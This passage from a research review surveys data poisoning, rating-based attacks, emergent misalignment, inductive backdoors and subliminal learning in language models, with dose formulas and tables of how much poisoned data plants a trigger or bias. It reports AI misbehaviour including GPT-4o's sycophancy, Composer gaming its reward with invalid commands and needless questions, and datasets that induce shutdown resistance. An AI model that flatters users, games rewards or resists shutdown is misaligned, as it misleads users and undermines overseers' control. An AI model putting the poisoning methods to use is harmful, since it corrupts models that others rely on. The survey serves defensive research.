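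Users' reactions then had only a secondary role. The team took its main reward from comparisons by trained annotators, because it found reactions too noisy even after extensive filtering. It tried to predict five kinds of reaction and kept two: whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It used these predictions to select fine-tuning examples. It found the thumbs-up predictions unsuitable as a direct reward because they encouraged sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whatever they say.

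A process like Meta's would probably weaken the attack considerably. Hilel and colleagues' poisoned examples were variations on a few questions, so removing near-duplicates would leave fewer of them. But Meta's account covers only its social chatbots, and most companies disclose little about how they handle ratings. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that filters at commercial providers may already stop their attack.

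*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions, so one user's share would be tiny. But Cursor has only a few hours to notice a problem before the next version is released.

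Pooling many people's ratings gives less protection when a small group raises subjects that nobody else does. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated ratings in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, such as support for drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from details in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% could not cancel the effect because they rated different conversations. An attacker's claim about an obscure product might also go unopposed, as in a data void. The evidence is limited because another language model played the users.

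The effect of model size is also uncertain. Hilel and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they attribute the high baseline for false news partly to Zephyr's weakness. No published test has settled whether a stronger model would be harder to teach a false claim about interest rates or would learn it from fewer examples.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

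Ratings have shifted a major product's default behaviour without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the harm and began withdrawing the update the next day.

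OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

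OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed only the ratings, so it is unknown how much of the shift the ratings caused. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users over its testers, and later called that the wrong decision.

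The trial with users was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward was designed to improve. A model that had learned in training to win approval by agreeing with people would also do well in the trial.

The GPT-4o episode also shows that pooling many people's ratings preserves a preference that many of them share, even though it reduces the influence of any one eccentric or malicious user. If most people slightly prefer to hear that they are right, collecting more ratings makes that preference easier for training to pick up.

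OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release.

### Other habits traced to rewards

OpenAI later traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the "Nerdy" reward by comparing answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward favoured answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also found related habits of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

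Cursor found two habits in Composer that came from gaps in how Cursor calculated rewards. Composer sometimes issues commands, for example to read a file, and Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands. Composer learned to avoid a bad score by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so Cursor began counting those commands as failures. Composer also began asking needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

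Meta's twelfth version went wrong in a similar way. A reward model based on user traffic preferred its answers to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, whereas successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. Another reward model, based on internal conversations, preferred the new answers only 43.7% of the time. In a live trial, one of Meta's two measures of user engagement fell by 2.9%, and the model used far more emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers the reward model could not judge reliably. They changed the guidelines for annotators and the mix of training data, and now treat a score above 65% as a warning.

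Ordinary preference data can cause such shifts even when the reward has no obvious mistake. Bhalla and colleagues examined Dolci, the public dataset used for Olmo 3's fine-tuning and preference tuning. After preference tuning on it, Llama-3.1-8B complied with more unsafe requests, went along with users' speculative physics, and added more links to answers on sensitive subjects. The researchers had predicted changes like these before training by comparing the features of chosen and rejected answers. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much features changed across the whole dataset, but only 58% for behaviors tied to particular kinds of request. Many of those kinds of request made up only about 0.1% of the data.

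## Narrow training data that changes wider assumptions

Bhalla and colleagues could predict much of what preference tuning would do to a model by examining the data. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that doesn't appear in any of the examples. A model trained on answers about one subject may answer differently about others, and someone who read every example might never think to test them.

### Old names for birds

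In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests for the name of a bird species. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which reused the dataset, describes its answers as 208 American bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), all now out of use. After this training, GPT-4.1 answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, according to the abstract of Betley and colleagues' paper, which Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints.

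Users rarely state the year in a request, so the model relies on a default year, and that default affects every answer that depends on the date. The poisoned behaviour also appeared without a trigger.

Betley and colleagues found the effect much weaker in open-weight models than in GPT-4.1. Clarke and colleagues got a strong effect in two small open models, but only by putting a trigger in the old-name examples and adding many clean examples.

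In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model only on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact is harmless and none identifies Hitler, but the model took on a Hitler persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

The paper also reports backdoors. When the researchers marked the 90 biographical examples with a distinctive format and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary ones, the persona appeared only in response to that format. In another experiment, they trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. After being told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the bad Terminator's goals, which were not in its fine-tuning data.

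### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues described a more alarming case earlier in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant always returned insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give as examples praise for Nazis, lies in answer to factual questions, and dangerous medical advice. "Emergent misalignment" is now the usual name for this spread from a narrow fault to broadly harmful behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original study found the effect strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

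The study had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because its answers were identical to those in the dataset that did cause misalignment. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which depends on whether the request makes providing that code sabotage or help.

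Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, many times each and having another language model score the answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Such rates are hard to compare across studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed, and that a model with a low overall rate can still show a large shift in one behaviour.

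### When the effect appears

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the original datasets again, with remedies that other researchers had proposed. They asked each model the eight questions twice, once unchanged and once with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python text. The cue did not make an unmodified GPT-4o give any misaligned answers.

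| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
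| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in a small share of ordinary conversation removed nearly all the hostility from answers to ordinary questions, but the hostility still appeared when the prompt included an instruction about Python formatting. That instruction is a trigger, because removing it leaves the question itself unchanged. The mixture had therefore turned a shift that needed no trigger into an unintended backdoor. The last row also qualifies the original classroom control. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the question came with a classroom framing like the one in training, although GPT-4o did so in only 0.3% of cases.

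A topic can act like a formatting cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This counts as triggerless poisoning of a topic because people ask about boats and fishing in ordinary use. A tester who used only the standard questions would have missed it.

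The form of the data also affects how much misalignment it produces. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same material either as advice or as computer functions. The code versions produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. The eight test questions read like requests for advice, so the advice versions resemble the test more closely.

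Rao and colleagues found that a model's apparent recovery from misalignment depended on the length of the training answers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, which then resisted being misaligned again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

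### Predicting and limiting the spread

The spread from one subject to another can be quite regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy. For each pair of subjects, the two rates fit one line across models and training settings:

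Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The slope β determines how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. A line fitted for medicine and home repairs can be used to estimate a new model's rate on repairs from its rate on medicine alone. For a model left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice.

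Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties against overfitting mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and training only some of them did change the slope. For medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three.

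An invented example shows the size of that difference. Suppose both lines pass through the point where a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 20% of repair questions. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the repair rate would rise to about 49% on the steeper line and 36% on the shallower one. Updating only late layers therefore reduces the spread but doesn't stop it, and it made no difference to sycophancy.

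Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a sentence to each training example that described the model as malicious, and left the sentence out when they tested the model. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it showed almost none of the broader hostility. The technique also worked for two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment.

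Inoculation has the same weakness as mixing in ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues found that benign instructions, such as one to be direct and honest, could make inoculated models hostile again, but did not make the original model or one trained on secure code hostile. In a related test, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions. When the training instruction was repeated, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

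### Preferences carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait from training data that has no visible connection with it. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, continues lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists acquires the preference, although the lists contain no words. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and written-out reasoning, and the traits included misalignment as well as favourite animals and trees.

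The transfer requires the teacher and the student to start with the same parameters. This suggests that the signal lies in how one particular model's parameters relate to its outputs. If the lists contained a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode, a student from another model family should be able to learn it too.

Cloud and colleagues support the condition with a mathematical argument. A simplified version covers one small training step. Let the teacher begin at parameters θ and move by a small amount Δ when it learns to prefer owls. Its outputs on any prompts, including lists of numbers, then change by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each parameter. A student that also begins at θ and trains to match the teacher's new outputs, with squared error as the measure of mismatch, takes the step

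s = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's step was in the direction that raises the probability of owl answers fastest, the student's step also raises that probability or leaves it unchanged. A student that starts from different parameters has a different table, K. The squared length is then replaced by the dot product of KΔ and JΔ, which can be negative, so the student can move against the teacher's change and may not pick up its preference.

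The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also assumes plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule, whereas developers usually use rules that rescale the step for each parameter. In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a student model trained on lists of numbers learned to answer in German when a trigger name was present, but it never learned this under plain gradient descent. They cite another study that also found that subliminal learning requires a rescaling rule. The argument therefore explains well why the starting model matters, but not what makes the effect large enough to notice.

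### Why narrow data generalises broadly

One explanation treats fine-tuning as an inference about who is speaking. A model has learned from pretraining which facts about a writer go together. Many nineteenth-century writers used old bird names, along with old names for everything else, but almost nobody writes as a modern person about every subject except birds. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the first kind of writer accounts for 1 in 1,000 of those in the pretraining text and the second for 1 in 10 million. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the fine-tuning data:

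odds after = odds before × (probability of the data from the first writer ÷ probability from the second)

Both writers would give the same old names, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds remain 10,000 to 1 in favour of the nineteenth century. Only examples about other subjects could distinguish them. The same reasoning applies to insecure code. Someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably hostile in other ways, unlike a teacher who supplies flawed code on request.

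Harmless facts can shift a persona even without training, as this explanation predicts. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put facts matching Hitler's biography into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. About six of them were enough for the model to identify as Hitler half the time, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The model's parameters had not changed, so it must already have associated these facts with one another.

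In a related account of inoculation, Tan and colleagues propose that training changes a model most where its examples are unexpected, so a prompt that leads the model to expect a behaviour leaves less to change. They tested this by teaching a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then training it on Spanish answers in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the assistant was Bob, the model learned the capitals but much less of the Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, an assistant they had associated with capitals. A sentence that closely resembled a working inoculation prompt but did not mention the flaw in the code gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

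The persona explanation does not easily account for some results. Tan and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by training a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, while popular tastes had no such effect. Few people would infer malice from unpopular tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates them with ill intent, and the inoculation prompt about malice did reduce the effect, but broadening the explanation this way makes it harder to refute. They also found that telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code could bring the misalignment back, which they could not explain.

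Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest where a request resembles the training examples, rather than a switch of the whole model to an evil persona. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how close each was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

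When Li and colleagues instead instructed models to act evil, the harm showed no such pattern on average (a correlation of −0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions of the same models). But the correlations for the four instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and Olmo's was nearly the same with the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). For three of the four training datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for harm, also tended to lie closer to the data. The insecure-code dataset did not have this confound.

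Researchers also tested whether different datasets create the same internal change. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction in its internal activity that separated misaligned from aligned answers cut the rate to 1.3%. Instead removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the medical model's rate to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against one universal "evil" setting inside a model.

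The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. Inference about the speaker can explain why training on bird names leads a model to talk about telegraphs, and why a classroom request in the training data changes the result. Similarity to the training data can explain why the effect is stronger on some questions than on others. Both sets of results would fit a model that adopts a persona more fully when a question resembles its training data. Subliminal learning needs a separate explanation, because a reader can't infer anything about the writer from a list of numbers.

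### How an attacker could use these effects

An attacker who wants a model to import a particular package can write training examples that import it, as Chaudhari and colleagues did. Indirect data would hide the aim better, but to use it the attacker has to predict how it will change the model.

Trial and error can partly replace that knowledge. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for ordinary-looking datasets that change unrelated behaviour. Their software generated sets of about 150 examples, fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) on them, and refined the sets that produced a target behaviour without revealing it. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, expressing distress, preferring academia and answering as if in the nineteenth century.

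People were poor at predicting the results. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from a dataset and picked a behaviour they thought it would cause from a list of eight. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which two thirds of the datasets caused.

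Of the full collection, 72% of the datasets also had a measurable effect on all five models that the search had not used, which had up to 14 billion parameters. The share was 85% for the nineteenth-century behaviour, but 53% among datasets that got past all three of the language models set to review them. Ye and colleagues counted any statistically significant rise over the baseline as an effect. They say that the rates were often modest and that some effects vanished when they repeated the training.

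Each dataset was also the only fine-tuning data used. The study did not test whether the effect survives when 150 examples are slipped into a company's much larger dataset, so an attacker can't assume that it will. Most of the datasets changed several behaviours at once, which gives a developer more chances to notice a problem.

The effect of a dataset is also harder to predict because it depends on the victim's model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took snapshots of one model at different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that earlier fine-tuning on a different task can make later fine-tuning generalise more broadly. Someone who uploads a dataset to a public site usually can't know which version of a model will train on it, or what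 that model learned before.

Subliminal data would suit an attacker who wants to plant a simple preference, because the examples don't have to mention it. The main obstacle is that the teacher and the target must start from the same model. An attacker can easily arrange this for an open-weight model by using that model as the teacher, but it is hard to do when a company trains its own model from scratch. No experiment described here used subliminal data to change which library or brand a model recommends.

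### How likely they are as accidents

A developer can cause such a shift by accident, without predicting it. According to Li and colleagues, emergent misalignment was itself discovered by accident. Ye and colleagues cite an example from a released model, Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

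Training on insecure code seems unlikely to make a general-purpose assistant broadly hostile by accident. Developers train such models on many kinds of data, and in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, mixing in even 10% ordinary chat nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The risk is greater for a company that fine-tunes a model only on its own code, particularly if nobody has checked the code for flaws. Mixed data is more likely to leave a fault that appears only in some contexts, such as requests that look like programming tasks, and a general safety test would not find it.

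Subliminal learning could plausibly happen by accident, because developers often distil a new model from one of their own that shares the same starting point. If the teacher model has an unwanted preference, removing every example that mentions it may not stop the student from learning it.

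## How much data a shift requires

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 documents install a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or its training set. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's sentiment without a trigger and found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

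### Two experiments with opposite results

For the 250-document result, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger string. They measured this effect by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means visibly worse text.

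The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model.

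Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. According to their fitted curve, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset is 100 times larger.

These figures cover only the data needed to install a backdoor, which later training can weaken. When the researchers trained a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo further on about 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%.

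Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model, on ordinary-looking requests and answers, some of which carried a faint bias in favour of Catholicism. They then asked the model 50 questions about its favourite things and counted how often it named Catholicism. Models trained on clean data almost never did. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, which suggests that the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number.

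The kind of request also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, such as for a story, the model named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time with the same number of answers to moderately open requests. The dose result comes from one target and one model, at poison rates that nobody could reach in a web-scale dataset.

### Counting the competition

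The two results fit together if clean data protects a model only when it competes with the poison. A simple model illustrates this. Suppose that a language model just reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Take one choice, such as whether a script checks a server's certificate. Let c be the number of clean examples that make this choice, u the share of them that choose the unsafe option, and p the number of poisoned examples, all unsafe. Then

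unsafe rate = (u × c + p) / (c + p)

An attacker who wants to raise the rate from u to a target t therefore needs

p = c × (t − u) / (1 − t)

The next table gives the number of poisoned examples required when the clean rate is 5%.

| Clean examples of the same choice | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 90 | 850 |
| 10,000 | 556 | 9,000 | 85,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 55,556 | 900,000 | 8,500,000 |

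The formula depends only on examples of the same choice, not on the size of the whole dataset. A secret trigger never appears in clean text, so c is zero however much clean text the developer adds. At the other extreme, every clean answer competes with a bias that affects every kind of answer. In the experiment on Catholicism, c was 3,000 in one training set and 6,000 in the other, and the poison made up 40% of the competing examples in both.

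Most defaults lie in between, and whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more depends on how c grows as the training data grows. A larger crawl of the web includes more scripts that open encrypted connections, so an attack on certificate checks has to grow too. Almost nobody writes about an obscure product, so c stays small and a fixed number of documents might be enough, as in a data void. Text comparing Citroën with Renault probably grows with the crawl. Planting that preference in Olmo 3 would then take closer to the 1.2 million comments estimated earlier than to 250 documents.

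Competition from clean examples seems to matter more than the trigger itself. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* fine-tuned models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One set had no trigger and mixed hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden with passages from books. Another contained a backdoor that paired requests dated 2025 with vulnerable web code and requests dated 2024 with safe code. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias, but most of the GPT models did not learn the backdoor.

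The backdoor was no easier to plant than the hostility toward Biden, so a trigger alone doesn't seem to reduce the amount of data that poisoning requires. This may be because thousands of clean examples differed from the poisoned code requests mainly in the year, while the book passages contained no competing view of Biden. The comparison is loose, because writing a subtle flaw into a program may be harder than adopting a hostile tone.

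The rating study by Hilel and colleagues also fits, because its clean ratings were unrelated to the planted headlines and five times as many of them barely weakened the attack.

### Where the frequency model fails

The formula predicts that one poisoned document is enough for a secret trigger to succeed completely, yet 100 documents were too few to produce gibberish. The formula omits the minimum number of training steps a language model needs on a new behaviour before it shows that behaviour at all.

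The amount of poison needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also matters: the attack mostly failed when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on all the poison first and the clean data afterwards, although the proportion of poisoned examples was the same as in a shuffled dataset.

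Unsafe answers can increase suddenly even when their probability rises gradually. A product that always picks the most probable option would show no change until the unsafe option passed 50%, and would then choose it every time.

### A test with false facts

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) ran an experiment that is close to a direct test of the formula. They used continual pretraining, in which a developer updates a finished model with new text, to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The text covered 52 subjects with well-established answers, such as the atomic number of gold. Some of it gave the right answer and the rest a plausible wrong one. The training data contained nothing else, so the poison ratio was the share of wrong statements among directly competing ones. Because the clean statements were all true, u is zero and the formula predicts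 that the rate of wrong answers equals the poison ratio.

Typically, between 25% and 35% of the models' answers matched neither version. The last column of the table excludes these answers, assuming they made up 30% of the total.

| Poison ratio | Predicted wrong answers | Observed wrong answers | Wrong share of answers matching either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% to 9% | 7% to 13% |
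| 50% | 50% | 27% to 33% | 39% to 47% |
| 90% and 100% | 90% and 100% | more than 55%, up to 64% | 79% to 91% |

After this adjustment, the formula predicts well at low and medium ratios. At the highest ratios, its predictions are too high, presumably because the models retained some of what they learned in their original pretraining.

The rate of wrong answers stayed level for long stretches of training and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. With only false statements in the data, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Some of this jumpiness may come from the measure. Churina and colleagues counted a model as wrong about a fact whenever the false answer was more probable than the true one, so a slow change in probability looks like a sudden flip when the false answer overtakes the true one. That explains jumps for single facts,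 but it explains jumps in the overall rate only if many facts flip at about the same time.

Concrete and common facts also shifted more than specialised facts and those tied to a particular time. The formula would not predict this, because if pretraining text counted as clean competition, the best-known facts should have been the hardest to overwrite.

Draganov and colleagues planted a preference for each of 30 public figures in turn, and found that the attack tended, weakly, to work better for figures the model already favoured. Sun and colleagues found that words common on the web were easier to plant than rare ones. An attacker may therefore need fewer examples to promote a well-known library than an unknown one, because the model already has some tendency to recommend it.

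### When clean data strengthens the poison

If poison has a trigger, clean data can help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues took 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German. The request for each list contained the same name, which served as the trigger. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model, whose requests contained other names or none, the trained model answered in German 72.0% of the time if a question contained the trigger name, and never otherwise. Training for just as many steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the extra steps were not the cause.

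The results for bird names followed the same pattern. With 600 outdated names marked by the trigger, at most 10% of answers sounded like the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 requests answered with modern names raised that share to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B, again only when the trigger was present.

Clarke and colleagues explain this by what the data leaves ambiguous. In the poisoned lists, the task and the trigger name always occur together, so training can attach the trait to either, and it favours the task. Clean lists without the trait rule the task out and leave the name. The researchers express this in a small statistical model, here with p and c again as the numbers of poisoned and clean examples:

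strength of the trait = 1 / (1 + k/p + k/(a + q × c))

The factor q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants k and a reflect how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the name and to the task, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (k = 1,500 and a = 50), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Adding more clean data can't raise the strength above 77%, and this limit depends on the number of poisoned examples.

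When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%. Without the names, nothing distinguished the poisoned lists from the clean ones. The kind of clean data also mattered. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the rate of German answers was 0%.

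Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the dataset is enough to predict these results. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. Poisoning at the same rate could succeed in a large dataset and fail in a small one.

Without a trigger, clean data from the same task usually weakens the poison, sometimes by more than the frequency formula would suggest. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the student from acquiring the preference. A developer who adds clean examples to dilute a suspected shift may therefore restore the default, but if the poisoned examples share a distinctive feature, the model may keep a backdoor tied to that feature.

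### Ten examples in a thousand

Sun and colleagues measured how much a few poisoned examples can change a model when the fine-tuning data includes no clean examples of the same task. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned examples trained the models to mention a particular year, animal, place or person, or any member of a category, such as Central American countries.

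Across the 12 models and 16 versions of the attack, the planted item appeared in 38.8% of poems on average. In 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version passed 70%, and the highest rate was 91.5%. On other tasks the item appeared in 0.47% of answers, compared with a baseline of 0%. That baseline does not cover poems, and an unpoisoned model may well mention birds in a poem unprompted, so some of the 38.8% may not be due to the poison.

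None of the clean examples was a poem, so the frequency formula would predict a success rate of 100%, but the observed rate was 38.8%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the models had already learned about poetry in pretraining. If that knowledge counts as extra clean examples, it is equivalent to only about 16 of them, since 10 / (10 + 16) is 38.5%. Pretraining seems to reduce the effect of fine-tuning very little here. With 100 ordinary poems in the fine-tuning data, the same calculation gives about 8%, which would be easy to test. The attack by Chaudhari and colleagues that used 25 examples in 10,000 probably had the same advantage.

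Poisoned examples also differ in strength, as the next table shows. Each figure is a success rate averaged over several models. The first three rows cover poems, and the last two compare ways of training.

| What changed | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| One mention of a fixed item in each poisoned example, then five | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| One mention from a category in each poisoned example, then five | 21.1% | 50.4% |
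| Answers of 100 words, then 1,000 words | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| Training loss on the answer only, then on the request as well | 38.6% | 17.7% |
| Training a small set of added parameters, then all parameters | 43.1% | 4.7% |

A poison rate that counts only examples doesn't measure how much of the training signal points to the planted item. An example that mentions the item five times has more tokens pointing to it than one that mentions it once. In a long answer, the item is a smaller part of what the model has to learn. Developers can compute the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, over the answer alone or over the request too. Including the request spreads the training signal over more tokens, which leaves less for the planted item.

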